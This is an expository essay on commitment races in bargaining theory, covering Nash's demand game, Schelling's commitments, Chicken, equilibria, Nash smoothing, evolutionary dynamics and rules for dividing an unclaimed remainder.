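# Commitment races in bargaining: committing to a share before seeing the other side's commitment

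## Dividing a resource by binding demands

Bargaining theory, a field shared by economics and game theory, studies how parties divide something they each want more of, when every party would rather accept some division than have none. One of its better-known ideas is that a party that binds itself to a large share, and can show the other side that it has done so, often gets that share. This becomes a problem when both parties can commit and neither yet knows what the other has done.

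Two agents must divide a pie of 100 units. Each writes down the share it demands and seals the paper in an envelope before seeing the other's demand. The demands are binding, so neither agent can later accept less, whatever the other demanded. The agents then open both envelopes.

If both agents demand 50 units, their demands add up to the whole pie and each gets 50. If both demand 45, the total is 90 and 10 units go unclaimed. If both demand 60, the total is 120, which is 20 more than the pie contains, so no division can give both agents what they have committed to take.

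### The rules that settle the outcome

The two demands determine the division on their own only if they add up to exactly the whole resource. Otherwise, the outcome also depends on the rules for what happens when the demands total less or more than the resource. What each agent sees before it commits matters too, because it affects how much the agent demands.

The mathematician John Nash supplied the usual rules for gaps and overlaps in his demand game. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, set the game out as follows. The players state their demands simultaneously and independently. If the demands are feasible together, each player receives its demand; if they are not, each receives its disagreement payoff, the amount it gets when no division takes place, which they set at zero. For a pie of size 1 and demands x₁ and x₂, this means that agent i receives

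xᵢ if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

If both agents demand 45, each gets 45 and the remaining 10 units are wasted. If both demand 60, neither gets anything, even though an even split would have given each of them 50.

Neither rule is required. The agents could instead split any gap between them, so that two demands of 45 give each agent 50, just as two demands of 50 do. There are even more ways to handle an overlap. In Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, each agent chooses after an overlap whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer at a cost. After two demands of 60, if one agent accepts and the other sticks, the first gets 40 less the cost and the second gets 60. If both stick, they get the disagreement outcome. In one of the games in Anbarci and Boyd's *Nash demand game and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, an overlap ends the bargaining with some probability,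 and otherwise a random draw selects one of the two demands to be carried out. If the draw takes place half the time and favours neither side, two demands of 60 are worth 25 units to each agent on average, compared with zero under Nash's rule. Whether 60 is a rash demand therefore depends heavily on the overlap rule, and a claim about how agents "should" commit means little without specifying that rule.

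The question of who sees whose commitment goes back to Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which imagines a culture where the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding, and everybody knows it. When two people there bargain face to face, each knowing the least favourable price the other would take, the first to speak has the advantage, because the other can only take the offer or leave it, and takes it. Schelling then has the parties bargain by letter. The oath binds at signing, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each may therefore sign before the other's letter comes, and if the two letters name incompatible prices, there is no sale. Schelling concludes that a party that cannot receive messages may have the advantage, if the other party knows this, because no letter can deter it from committing.

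The two agents are in the same position as the letter-writers. If one had opened its envelope in front of the other first, the second agent would have known how much was left when it wrote its demand.

### What a commitment is

Economists in the 1950s regarded the outcome of a bargain between a single buyer and a single seller as indeterminate, because both would prefer any price within some range to no sale, and they had no basis for predicting which price the two would agree on. Schelling had met this problem in practice. According to *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024), he had worked on the Marshall Plan and then reviewed foreign-aid proposals for the White House, and aid negotiations motivated his 1956 essay more than the contest with the Soviet Union did. He looked for the answer in tactics, especially those whose essence was "some voluntary but irreversible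 sacrifice of freedom of choice".

His house buyer shows how such a sacrifice helps. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this, so it does the buyer no good just to say that he won't pay more than $16,000. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he really will refuse to go higher. He need only show the seller the contract to prove it. As long as the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale and does not refuse out of spite, the buyer gets his price.

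In Schelling's example, union officials bind themselves to a wage demand without a contract. They want $2 and expect the management to counter with $1.60. Before or during the talks, they persuade the members that the management could pay $2, and perhaps that negotiators who come back with much less are incompetent. After that, the officials could not accept less even if they wanted to, either because they no longer control the members or because they would lose their posts, so the management faces a strike that the officials can no longer call off.

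A commitment here is a step that removes or penalises an agent's option of later accepting less than its demand. The buyer's bet penalises that option, while a purchasing agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months no longer has it. An agent is flexible if it has taken no such step and can still adapt to whatever the other demands.

Real commitments are seldom as firm or as clear as those in the sealed-envelope model. The seller of the house can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet, warning that otherwise the house will go for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Schelling conceded that most contractual commitments have this weakness, since they move the negotiation to somebody else in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or persuade. He added that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing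 themselves, and that often neither side can tell how strong a commitment is. The sealed-envelope model leaves out these complications, so it is a useful starting point but describes wage talks poorly.

An announcement is weaker than a commitment, even when the two use the same words. In Schelling's imagined culture, only some people believe in the oath. When a buyer who believes in it says "$16,000, cross my heart", his offer is final, but when a seller who does not believe in it says "$19,000", both of them know he is only bargaining. An agent that declares it will take no less than 60 units of the pie, but remains able to take 40, is not committed, and an opponent who understands this can hold out for 60. A declaration can become a commitment if the speaker would lose an intolerable amount of prestige or bargaining reputation by going back on it, and the other side knows this. A commitment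 that the other party does not know about cannot influence that party, and Schelling called it a needless surrender of flexibility.

Threats also differ from commitments in being conditional. *Strategic moves and commitment*, a set of teaching notes on behavioural economics, uses "commitment" only for unconditional moves, while a threat attaches a bad consequence to the other player's failure to do what the threatener wants. In its example, a customer threatens to complain about poor service. Complaining is a nuisance, so once the service has been bad, the customer's payoff is −1 with a complaint and 1 without. The company can work this out, so it ignores the threat and provides bad service, which earns it 2 instead of 1.

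On the pie, an agent bound to 60 leaves the other a choice between 40 and nothing, and has no further decision to make. An agent might instead threaten, "If you demand more than 40, I will turn down whatever you leave me." If the other then binds itself to 60, carrying out the threat means giving up 40 units for nothing. Schelling characterized the threats that interested him as ones the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after. To be believed, the agent must first bind itself to refusing if the other demands more than 40, which is a commitment to a response rather than to a fixed demand.

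### Best replies, equilibria and improvements

A few terms from game theory describe more exactly what is wrong with demands of 45 and 45 or 60 and 60. They are all easy to define for Nash's demand game.

An agent's best reply to the other agent's demand is the demand that gets it the most. If the other agent demands 60, the best reply is 40, because asking for 39 gives away a unit and asking for 41 creates an overlap and gets nothing. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best reply to all the others. (A strategy is a player's full plan of action, which here is just a demand.) The pair 50 and 50 is a Nash equilibrium. The pair 45 and 45 is not, because either agent could have got 55 by asking for it. The pair 60 and 60 is not one either, because either agent could have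 got 40 instead of nothing. Two agents can still end up at 60 and 60 if each wrongly expects the other to demand 40, since 60 is the best reply to 40.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for caring about equilibria. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would prefer to deviate from it, so the players could not all go on believing it. This argument is powerful when a game has a single equilibrium, but it is little help in predicting how the pie will be divided, because any two demands that add up to exactly the whole pie are an equilibrium, whether 50 and 50 or 90 and 10.

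A strategy is dominated when some other strategy does at least as well whatever the opponent does, and better in at least one case. (This is weak domination; a strictly dominated strategy does worse in every case.) Demanding 0 is dominated by demanding 1, which never earns less and usually earns one unit more. Few demands are dominated. Demanding 50 does not dominate demanding 40, for example, because against an opponent who demands 60, a demand of 40 earns 40 and a demand of 50 earns nothing. Even demanding the whole pie is not dominated, because it is the best reply to an opponent who demands nothing.

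A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from 45 and 45 to 50 and 50 is a Pareto improvement, and so is moving to 55 and 45, where one agent takes the entire gap. If the demands overlap and both agents get nothing, any division that gives at least one of them something is a Pareto improvement. Moving from 50 and 50 to 60 and 40 is not, since one agent loses 10. Fairness is not part of the definition, so once the whole pie is divided, no Pareto improvement is possible, however lopsided the shares.

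### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both die. Each driver therefore wants to do the opposite of what they expect the other to do. So the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one where the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, and one where they switch roles.

The pie contains the same game. Let each agent choose between a bold demand of 60 and a modest one of 40, under Nash's rules:

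| | Other demands 40 | Other demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent demands 40** | 40 and 40 | 40 and 60 |
| **Agent demands 60** | 60 and 40 | 0 and 0 |

The first number in each cell goes to the agent and the second to the other agent. The best reply to 40 is 60, and the best reply to 60 is 40, as with the cars. The one difference is that an agent that demands 40 gets 40 whether the other demands 40 or 60, because the unclaimed 20 is wasted when both demand 40. If they split that 20 equally, each would get 50, and the table would be the usual form of Chicken.

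Now suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, in full view of the other. That car can only go straight, so the other driver swerves to avoid dying. Schelling compared such moves to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which asks which party was last able to prevent an accident. Here, that is the driver who still has a wheel. *Strategic moves and commitment* points out that the move works only if the other driver can observe it and nobody can reverse it. It would fail if the first driver had a spare wheel under the seat. When dividing the pie, an agent that visibly binds itself to 60 before the other has written anything reduces the table to its bottom row, where the other's best reply is 40.

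Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver can still steer. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, points to the case in which both drivers throw theirs out at the same moment. Neither sees the other do it in time to respond, and they crash. This corresponds to the cell of the table with two zeros, which the letter-writers reach when their letters cross. Schelling thought that recognising this danger would itself discourage people from committing, and surely it does to some extent. But an agent that holds back gets only 40 if the other commits.

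In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment, because a commitment wins only against an agent that can still change its demand. The risk is that both commit without knowing the other has done so, and their demands add up to more than the whole resource.

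## Which pairs of demands are stable

Suppose two agents play Nash's demand game, and neither can wait to see what the other does. Any share that neither demands is wasted, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. What should each agent demand?

### Exact fits and mutual overreach

Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly the whole is an equilibrium, because an agent that changed only its own demand would either get less or push the total too high and get nothing. Skyrms adds in *Evolution of the Social Contract* that the equilibrium is strict when both demands are positive, meaning that an agent that changed only its own demand would be worse off.

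The only other equilibrium is for both agents to demand the whole pie. Neither can then gain by asking for less, because the other's demand leaves nothing. If the demands exceed the pie in any other way, at least one agent could gain by asking for only what the other leaves. If they add up to less than the pie, either agent could gain by asking for more.

That last equilibrium is fragile. If there is some chance that the other agent will demand only 45, demanding 55 has some expected value, while demanding 100 still has none. Skyrms makes the same point about a population in which everybody demands 100. A few newcomers who demand 45 mostly get nothing, but they get 45 whenever they meet each other, so they do better than the rest and their numbers grow.

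Pairs of demands that add up to exactly the whole are more stable, but there are far too many of them, and rationality doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach one. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) imagine two players, Jack and Jill, who are both rational, know this about each other, know that they know it, and so on. Jack demands 90 because he expects Jill to demand 10, which he expects because he thinks she expects him to demand 90. Jill demands 75 for the same kind of reason. Each has reasoned correctly from a wrong guess about the other, but they get nothing because their demands add up to more than 100.

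Impartiality alone does not narrow down the exact fits. Suppose the agents agree on two shares before a referee decides who gets which. In John Harsanyi's version, the referee tosses a fair coin. Skyrms observes that an agent that cares only about its average amount is then as happy with shares of 99 and 1 as with 50 and 50, so all the exact fits remain. John Rawls has the agents guard against the worst case, which produces the even split. But it is unclear why both agents should be so pessimistic, since the referee cannot give the smaller share to both of them.

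### Mixing demands of 40 and 60

The version of Chicken with demands of 40 and 60 also has an equilibrium in which each agent chooses at random. Suppose the other agent asks for 40 with probability p. Asking for 40 then earns 40 for certain, and asking for 60 earns 60p on average. The two are equally good when 60p = 40, so p = 2/3. If both agents ask for 40 with probability 2/3 and for 60 with probability 1/3, neither can gain by doing anything else.

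This holds even if the agents can demand other amounts. A demand below 40 earns less than 40. A demand between 40 and 60 succeeds only when the other agent asks for 40, so on average it earns two thirds of the amount demanded, which is also less than 40. A demand above 60 never succeeds.

| Demands | Probability | Units lost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 4/9 | 20 |
| 40 and 60, either way round | 4/9 | 0 |
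| 60 and 60 | 1/9 | 100 |

The average loss is 4/9 × 20 + 1/9 × 100 = 20 units, and each agent expects 40. An agent would get the same by always asking for 40, because on average the losses from overlapping demands cancel the gains from successful bold ones.

The same calculation works for any modest demand a below one half, paired with a bold demand of 1 − a. Each agent makes the modest demand with probability a/(1 − a) and receives a on average, so together they lose an average of 1 − 2a. With demands of 49 and 51 out of 100, the agents overlap about once in 650 encounters and lose 2 units on average. With 10 and 90, they overlap 79% of the time and lose 80 units on average. The rules don't determine which of these pairs the agents have in mind.

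It is hard to see why a single agent would choose 40 with probability 2/3 in particular, since both demands give it the same expected payoff. The equilibrium makes better sense as a description of a population. Alexander and Skyrms list the same proportions among the stable states of a large group whose members meet at random, with two thirds always demanding 40 and one third always demanding 60.

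### Best replies to an uncertain demand

In an equilibrium, each agent is right about how the other behaves, but an agent that commits blind has only beliefs about this. Its best demand maximises the size of the demand multiplied by the probability that it will fit with the other agent's demand. A larger demand gives the agent more if it fits, but is less likely to fit.

Suppose the agent thinks the other side's demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A demand of x fits if the other side asks for no more than 100 − x, which has probability (100 − x)/100. The agent's expected payoff is therefore x(100 − x)/100, which is highest at a demand of 50, where it equals 25 units.

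This result depends on the range of demands the agent considers possible, so it does not show that ignorance favours the even split. Suppose instead that the agent thinks the other's demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60. The agent now has a much better idea of what the other will do, though the other's average demand is still 50. A demand of 40 is sure to fit. Above 40, each additional unit lowers the chance of a fit by five percentage points, so a demand of x is worth x(60 − x)/20, which falls steadily from x = 40 to x = 60. Asking for 40 is worth 40 units and asking for 50 is worth only 25, so the careful agent asks for 40.

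As doubt grows, the best demand first falls and then rises. If the range is 45 to 55, the best demand is 45. As the range widens, the best demand falls with its lower end, reaching a minimum of 33⅓ when the range is 33⅓ to 66⅔. Beyond that, a completely safe demand gives away too much, so some risk is worth taking. For a range of 20 to 80, the best demand is 40.

Two agents who each think the other will demand between 40 and 60 will each ask for 40 and waste 20 units. If each expected the other to ask for 40, each would ask for 60, and both would get nothing.

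A belief that the other agent will ask for *exactly* 50 does support the even split. Suppose an agent assigns some probability to that demand and spreads the rest evenly from 40 to 60. If the probability of exactly 50 is at least two thirds, the agent's best demand is 50. If it is 60%, the best demand is 45, and if it is one half or less, the best demand is 40. So the agent must be fairly confident, though not certain, that the other will ask for exactly half, and expecting a demand of "about half" is not enough.

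### Nash's smoothing and the bargaining solution

Nash knew that his game had too many equilibria. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways of arriving at a single division. One starts from axioms about what a solution should be like, and the other models the negotiation as a game in which the players act independently. In the version published in 1953, which Duman and Trockel quote, Nash proposed comparing the "relative stabilities" of the equilibria by slightly blurring the line between compatible and incompatible demands.

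Let h(x₁, x₂) be the probability that a pair of demands turns out to be feasible. It equals 1 as long as the demands fit into the pie, and falls quickly but smoothly towards 0 as they overlap. One way to picture this is that the pie may turn out slightly larger than the agents think. Each agent now maximises its demand times the probability that the pair is feasible: x₁h for the first and x₂h for the second. At an interior maximum,

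h + x₁h₁ = 0 and h + x₂h₂ = 0,

where h₁ and h₂ are the rates at which h changes as x₁ and x₂ rise. On a simple pie, h depends only on the total demanded, so h₁ = h₂. It follows that x₁ = x₂, and as the blurring shrinks to nothing, both demands tend to one half.

The two agents' incentives balance only when their demands are equal. Asking for one more unit raises the risk of failure equally whichever agent does it, but the agent with the larger demand loses more if the bargain fails. Near 70 and 30, the first agent wants to lower its demand at a point where the second still wants to raise its own.

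Duman and Trockel use the bell-shaped function h = exp(−(s − 1)²/ε) for totals above 1, where s is the total demanded and ε measures the amount of blurring. The equilibrium total then satisfies s(s − 1) = ε. With ε = 0.01, each agent demands about 50.5 units, and the pair is feasible about 99% of the time.

The argument also covers cases in which the agents value the pie differently, and there it leads to the *Nash bargaining solution*. Let u₁ and u₂ be the agents' payoffs from a division, measured in utility (how much they value what they get, including how they feel about risk), and let d₁ and d₂ be their disagreement payoffs. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible division, with each agent getting at least its disagreement payoff, that maximises the product

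(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

If both disagreement payoffs are zero, the two conditions for the smoothed game give x₁h₁ = x₂h₂, where x₁ and x₂ are now demands for utility. As the blurring shrinks, this becomes the condition for maximizing the product x₁x₂ on the boundary of the feasible set.

If both agents value each unit equally and disagreement gives them nothing, the Nash bargaining solution splits 100 units 50–50. If disagreement would give the first agent 20 units, the product of the agents' gains is (x − 20)(100 − x), where x is the first agent's share, and the solution gives it 60. Risk aversion also changes the split. If disagreement again gives both agents nothing, but the first agent's utility is the number of units it gets and the second's is the square root of its units, the product is largest when the first gets 66⅔ units and the second gets 33⅓. The second agent gets less because it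 is risk-averse, so it gains less from another unit relative to what it would lose if the bargain failed.

Nash had derived the same solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) from general assumptions about the bargainers, without modelling any demands. For a symmetric pie, it is enough to assume that the agents waste nothing and that agents in identical positions get identical shares. To extend the result to other problems, Nash also assumed that the solution does not depend on the scale used to measure each agent's utility, and that it does not change when options the agents would not have chosen are removed.

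Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted Nash's mathematics in the 1950s but wrote, as Duman and Trockel report, that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Their objection has some force, because what the smoothing argument establishes depends on how the game is blurred. If the pie is equally likely to have any size from 100 to 110 units, the probability that a pair is feasible falls by ten percentage points for every unit demanded above 100. An agent with a demand of 30 that asks for one more unit gains 1 unit if the pair is feasible but has a 10% chance of losing everything, so it does better to keep its original demand. Every exact fit in which each agent demands at least 10 units therefore remains an equilibrium. Nash's argument shows that the even split is the only division that has an equilibrium near it under every blurring in the class he allowed, so it gives an agent a reason to choose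 that split only if the agent cares about this property.

Duman and Trockel question the class itself. They construct blurrings in which the chance of success falls faster for one agent than for the other, and show that every efficient division passes the corresponding test for exactly one degree of this asymmetry. If the second agent's chances fall one and a half times as fast (on a logarithmic scale), the division that passes is 60 and 40. They conclude that the symmetric solution is special only in being symmetric. If h describes a fact about the pie that both agents know, one can object that a given pair of demands should succeed or fail for both of them together, since they face the same pie. The objection is weaker if h stands for what each agent privately believes, because the two may well disagree about how forgiving the situation is.

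### Demands that tremble

A more natural source of blurring is that agents don't always demand what they mean to. Carlsson (1991), in *A Bargaining Model Where Parties Make Errors*, studied a buyer and a seller who each name a price for an indivisible object. A random error shifts each price, and they trade if the buyer's shifted price is at least as high as the seller's. He claimed that as the errors become small, an equilibrium approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

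Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, argues that Carlsson's proof fails. Carlsson's errors have a maximum size, so trade may be certain, possible or impossible depending on how far apart the two intended prices are, and each case needs its own payoff formula. Carlsson used one formula throughout and differentiated it incorrectly, so his conclusion is unproved but not refuted. In Van Essen's simpler model, each error is equally likely to be any value between −z and z, and each side gets the share implied by its own price after the error is added. The result holds in this model, where there is only one equilibrium in which trade can occur, and it tends to the even split as z shrinks.

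With a pie of 100 units and errors of up to 10, each agent aims at about 43.7 units under his equilibrium condition. This leaves a safety margin of 12.6 units, but the demands still exceed the pie about 7% of the time, so each agent expects about 40 units. If the errors are never larger than 1, each aims at about 49. Unlike Nash's agents, who aim slightly above half, these agents aim below it because an error in this model can make otherwise compatible demands exceed the pie.

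Trembling does not always remove the equilibrium in which both sides demand too much. Van Essen finds that some equilibria without trade survive, in which both sides name prices so extreme that no error could make them compatible. With a pie of 100 and errors of up to 10, both agents demand 110 or more. If they can't aim higher than 100, this equilibrium disappears. The other agent's demand will sometimes slip below 100, so an agent does better to aim at about 10, which will sometimes fit within what is left.

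Van Essen motivates his model with online markets, where neither trader knows exactly how the software rounds or garbles a price. He suggests that this uncertainty can coordinate their behaviour, and it is important that they share it. Each agent in the model knows how large the errors are, knows that the other knows it, and expects the other to play the trading equilibrium.

### Populations that learn

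The evolutionary models assume much less reasoning by individual agents, and in the simplest ones agents don't reason at all. Each agent has a fixed demand, and random pairs from a large population play the game. Demands that earn more than average become more common in the next generation, through reproduction or imitation. This process is called the replicator dynamics.

If everyone makes the same demand, only 50 is stable. In a population that demands 60, everyone earns nothing, so a newcomer that asks for a little less than 40 does better. In a population that demands 30, a newcomer can gain by asking for more. But a population can also settle into a mixture. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, describes one in which half the members demand two thirds of the pie and half demand one third. Members who demand two thirds get it half the time, while those who demand one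 third always get it, so both types earn the same on average and neither spreads. This is the mixed equilibrium again, with a = 1/3, and it wastes a third of the pie on average.

Alexander and Skyrms measured how often populations end up in such traps. They started 100,000 simulated populations from random mixtures of demands, with a pie divided into ten parts, and ran the replicator dynamics on each. The losses in the last column are calculated as 1 − 2a.

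| Demands in the final population | Number of runs | Average loss per pair, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 only | 62,209 | 0 |
| 40 and 60 | 27,469 | 20 |
| 30 and 70 | 8,801 | 40 |
| 20 and 80 | 1,483 | 60 |
| 10 and 90 | 38 | 80 |

The even split is the most likely result, but more than a third of the populations ended in a wasteful mixture, and the average loss over all the runs is about 10 units. With finer or coarser divisions of the pie, between 57% and 63% of the starting points led to the even split. However, the most common mixture wastes less when the division is finer. With a hundred parts, that mixture is 49 and 51, which wastes only 2 units.

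Occasional mistakes can free a population from a trap. Peyton Young showed this in 1993 with agents that sample recent demands, usually make the best reply to them, and occasionally do something else. As these deviations become rarer, the share of time the population spends at the even split approaches one. Young called such a state stochastically stable. The result requires the two sides to be alike. If one side samples more past demands than the other, the favoured division can be uneven. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009) found that the stochastically stable division can also change when agents deviate only towards demands that would benefit them if enough others did the same.

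Alexander and Skyrms complain that Young's explanation "lives at infinity". In a population of 10,000 that has settled on 40 and 60, about 3,333 agents demand 60. A demand of 50 fails against these agents and succeeds against everyone else, so it earns more than 40 on average only if fewer than 2,000 agents demand 60. That requires at least 1,334 agents to switch from 60 to 50 at the same time. If one agent in a hundred experiments in a given round, only about 33 of the 3,333 will try anything new, so the wait would be extremely long. Leaving the even split is harder still, since more than 2,000 agents would have to start demanding 60 before anyone else did better by demanding 40. The even split therefore wins in the long run, but this may take longer than any population lasts.

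Escape is much quicker if agents deal with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each played against the eight agents around it and then copied the most successful of them. The even split took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. A patch of agents demanding 50 does well because those inside it deal only with each other and always get their share. The patch grows as agents at its edge copy them.

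To check whether the neighbourhoods were responsible, they ran the same copying rule but gave every agent eight new random partners in each generation. The even split then won only 6,833 times out of 10,000, compared with 9,972 times on the grid. So the near-certain success of equal division depended on agents dealing repeatedly with the same neighbours.

Agents can also coordinate by looking at who they are dealing with. Skyrms describes a model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young in which each agent carries one of two visible tags and can adjust its demand to the other's tag. In one possible outcome, agents with the same tag share equally, but when the tags differ, those with one tag always demand two thirds and those with the other always demand one third. These demands add up to the whole, so nothing is wasted, but one group always gets less when dealing with the other, even though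 the tags need not reflect any other difference between the agents.

### Two agents that have never met

Two agents with no shared history who commit blind lack the record of past demands that Young's agents can consult. They also differ from agents in the replicator dynamics, who may never have met but come from the same population, whose past shaped their demands. If one agent comes from a population that has settled on 50 and the other from one that has settled on 40 and 60, their demands add up to more than 100 a third of the time and otherwise leave 10 unclaimed.

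Nash's argument requires no history, but each agent must expect the other to treat the problem the same way. An agent that has reached 50 through the smoothing argument still has to judge whether the other has done so too. If it is less than two thirds confident of this, and thinks the other might otherwise ask for anything from 40 to 60, it should ask for less than half. The mathematics can't justify that confidence, but among people a common norm probably does, and subjects in simple experiments of this kind usually settle on half.

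The best argument for an even split between strangers is simpler than any of these models. If the agents know that their positions are identical and that they reason identically, they will make the same demand, and 50 is the largest demand both can make without exceeding the total. Only the even split satisfies both of the underlying principles that Alexander and Skyrms state: equity, which treats symmetric positions symmetrically, and optimality, which rules out a division if another would be better for everyone.

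But this works only if both agents see the situation as symmetric in the same respect. In the earlier example, one agent values every unit equally and the other's utility is the square root of its units. If the first follows the Nash bargaining solution, it demands 66⅔. If the second thinks the units should be split equally, it demands 50. Each is using a respectable standard of fairness and neither is trying to exploit the other, but their demands add up to 116⅔, so under these rules they both get nothing.

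## What becomes of an unclaimed remainder

An agent that fears the two demands will add up to more than the whole pie can ask for less, and if both agents do this, part of the pie goes unclaimed. Under Nash's rule, nobody gets that part. But if two people each asked for 45 of 100 coins, they would surely do something with the 10 left on the table. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, call abandoning the rest "a strange outcome for successful bargaining". The outcome is less strange if the agents have no further dealings once their demands are known.

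When agents predict each other correctly, the rule for an unclaimed remainder hardly matters. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) assumes that compatible demands are met and any remainder is wasted. As in Nash's game, no equilibrium leaves a remainder. The same is true if the agents share the remainder, as long as neither gets all of it, because an agent that raises its demand to cover the remainder then gets all of it instead of a part.

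A remainder can also appear when demands overlap. If two agents demand 60 each and both back down, each accepts the 40 that the other offered, and 20 units are left over. Dutta leaves these undivided too, and notes that dividing them would not change his results. In his model, an agent that expects the other to back down always does better by sticking to its own demand, so the two never back down together in equilibrium.

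All the exact fits remain equilibria when the agents share the gap, so the gap rule does not help them choose one. But it changes how much an agent loses by asking for too little, which matters a lot to an agent that has to guess.

### Sharing the remainder

In his earlier model of uncertain commitment, Dutta gives each agent its own demand plus half of any gap. On a pie of size 1, a demand of x against a compatible demand of y therefore pays

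x + (1 − x − y)/2 = (1 + x − y)/2.

With the remainder split equally, two demands of 45 now give each agent 50 units, and demands of 45 and 35 give the agents 55 and 45. Asking for one more unit gains an agent only half a unit, because it would have received the other half anyway. If overlapping demands still leave both agents with nothing, as under Nash's rule, asking for more carries the same risk as before for half the gain.

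Take again the agent that thinks the other's demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. With equal splitting, a demand of x still fits with probability 1 − x. When it fits, the average gap is (1 − x)/2, and the agent gets half of that. Its expected payoff is therefore

(1 − x)(x + (1 − x)/4) = (1 − x)(1 + 3x)/4,

which is highest at x = 1/3, where it also equals 1/3. The best demand falls from 50 to 33.3 units, and the expected payoff rises from 25 to 33.3.

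The gap can also be split unequally. In Carlsson's model of a buyer and a seller, as Van Essen describes it, the price lies a fixed fraction of the way between the two bids, so each side gets a fixed fraction of the gap. If an agent gets a fraction f, the same calculation gives a best demand of (1 − f)/(2 − f) and an expected payoff of 1/(2(2 − f)). The best demand falls as f rises, from 44.4 units for an agent that gets 20% of the gap to 16.7 for one that gets 80%.

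Connell and Rasmusen prefer to divide the whole pie in proportion to the demands, so that demands of 20 and 30 units from a pie of 100 yield 40 and 60. They treat a demand as a degree of toughness in negotiation. If both sides are too tough, the talks fail; otherwise, the shares depend on their relative toughness. Under this rule, if the other side's demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, demanding a fraction x of the pie yields an average share of x ln(1/x). This average is highest at x = 1/e, or a demand of about 36.8 units.

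The table compares the rules. In the last row, the agent whose demand is in question gets the entire gap.

| Rule for the gap | Payoffs from demands of 20 and 30 | Best demand if the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets it | 20 and 30 | 50 | 25 |
| Equal split | 45 and 55 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| In proportion to demands | 40 and 60 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
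| All to the first agent | 70 and 30 | 0 | 50 |

If two cautious agents split the unclaimed remainder equally, their caution does no harm. When each expects the other to demand between 40 and 60 out of 100, both still ask for 40, but they then split the remaining 20 and end up with 50 each.

However, asking for 50 becomes harder to justify, because an agent that asks for slightly less now loses only half of the amount it gives up. To justify asking for 50, an agent that otherwise expects the other to ask for anything from 40 to 60 must be about 82% confident that the other will ask for exactly 50, up from two thirds under Nash's rule.

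Equal splitting also makes bold demands less tempting. Against an opponent who asks for 40, a demand of 60 earns 20 units more than a demand of 40 under Nash's rule, but only 10 more with equal splitting. This changes the equilibrium in which agents randomise between a modest demand a and a bold demand 1 − a. Connell and Rasmusen calculate that under proportional sharing each agent makes the modest demand with probability 2a. The same holds for equal splitting, because both rules give each agent half the pie when their demands are equal and modest. With demands of 40 and 60, equal splitting reduces the frequency of overlapping demands from 11% to 4%, and the agents' average loss from 20 units to 4. With demands of 10 and 90, the loss falls only from 80 units to 64, because almost all of it comes from overlaps, and no rule for dividing an unclaimed remainder can recover that part.

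### Leaving the remainder to one agent

An agent that is sure to get everything the other leaves gains nothing by committing to a demand of its own, at least when neither can see the other's commitment before making its own. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) studies a game in which this happens. A proposer and a responder divide 12 euros in whole euros. They first commit simultaneously to the least they will take, and then see each other's commitments. The proposer then offers a division, which the responder accepts or rejects. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder gets nothing.

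This second stage is an ultimatum game, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A responder that cares only about money accepts any offer that meets its commitment, so the proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest. If the proposer has committed to 5 and the responder to 4, the proposer gets 8, its own 5 plus the unclaimed 3.

Now compare a proposer that commits to 6 with one that makes no commitment:

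- If the responder commits to 6 or less, the proposer offers that amount and keeps the rest in either case.
- If the responder commits to 7, 8 or 9, the committed proposer cannot make a deal and gets 2. The uncommitted one gives the responder what it demands and keeps 5, 4 or 3.
- If the responder commits to 10 or more, the proposer gets 2 in either case.

Committing to 6 never earns the proposer more than making no commitment, and sometimes earns it less, so making no commitment weakly dominates committing to 6. The same is true of every commitment of 4 or more.

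This is only weak dominance, so a proposer that is certain the responder will commit to 6 loses nothing by committing to 6 as well. That pair is still an equilibrium, as is every other exact fit that gives the proposer at least 2. The proposer has a positive reason to hold back here only if it is unsure what the responder will commit to. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), it has a reason even when it is certain, because commitments carry a small cost that rises with the amount. The proposer's best commitment is then always zero, whatever the responder has committed to, because a larger commitment adds cost without improving the division, and one that is too large also loses the deal.

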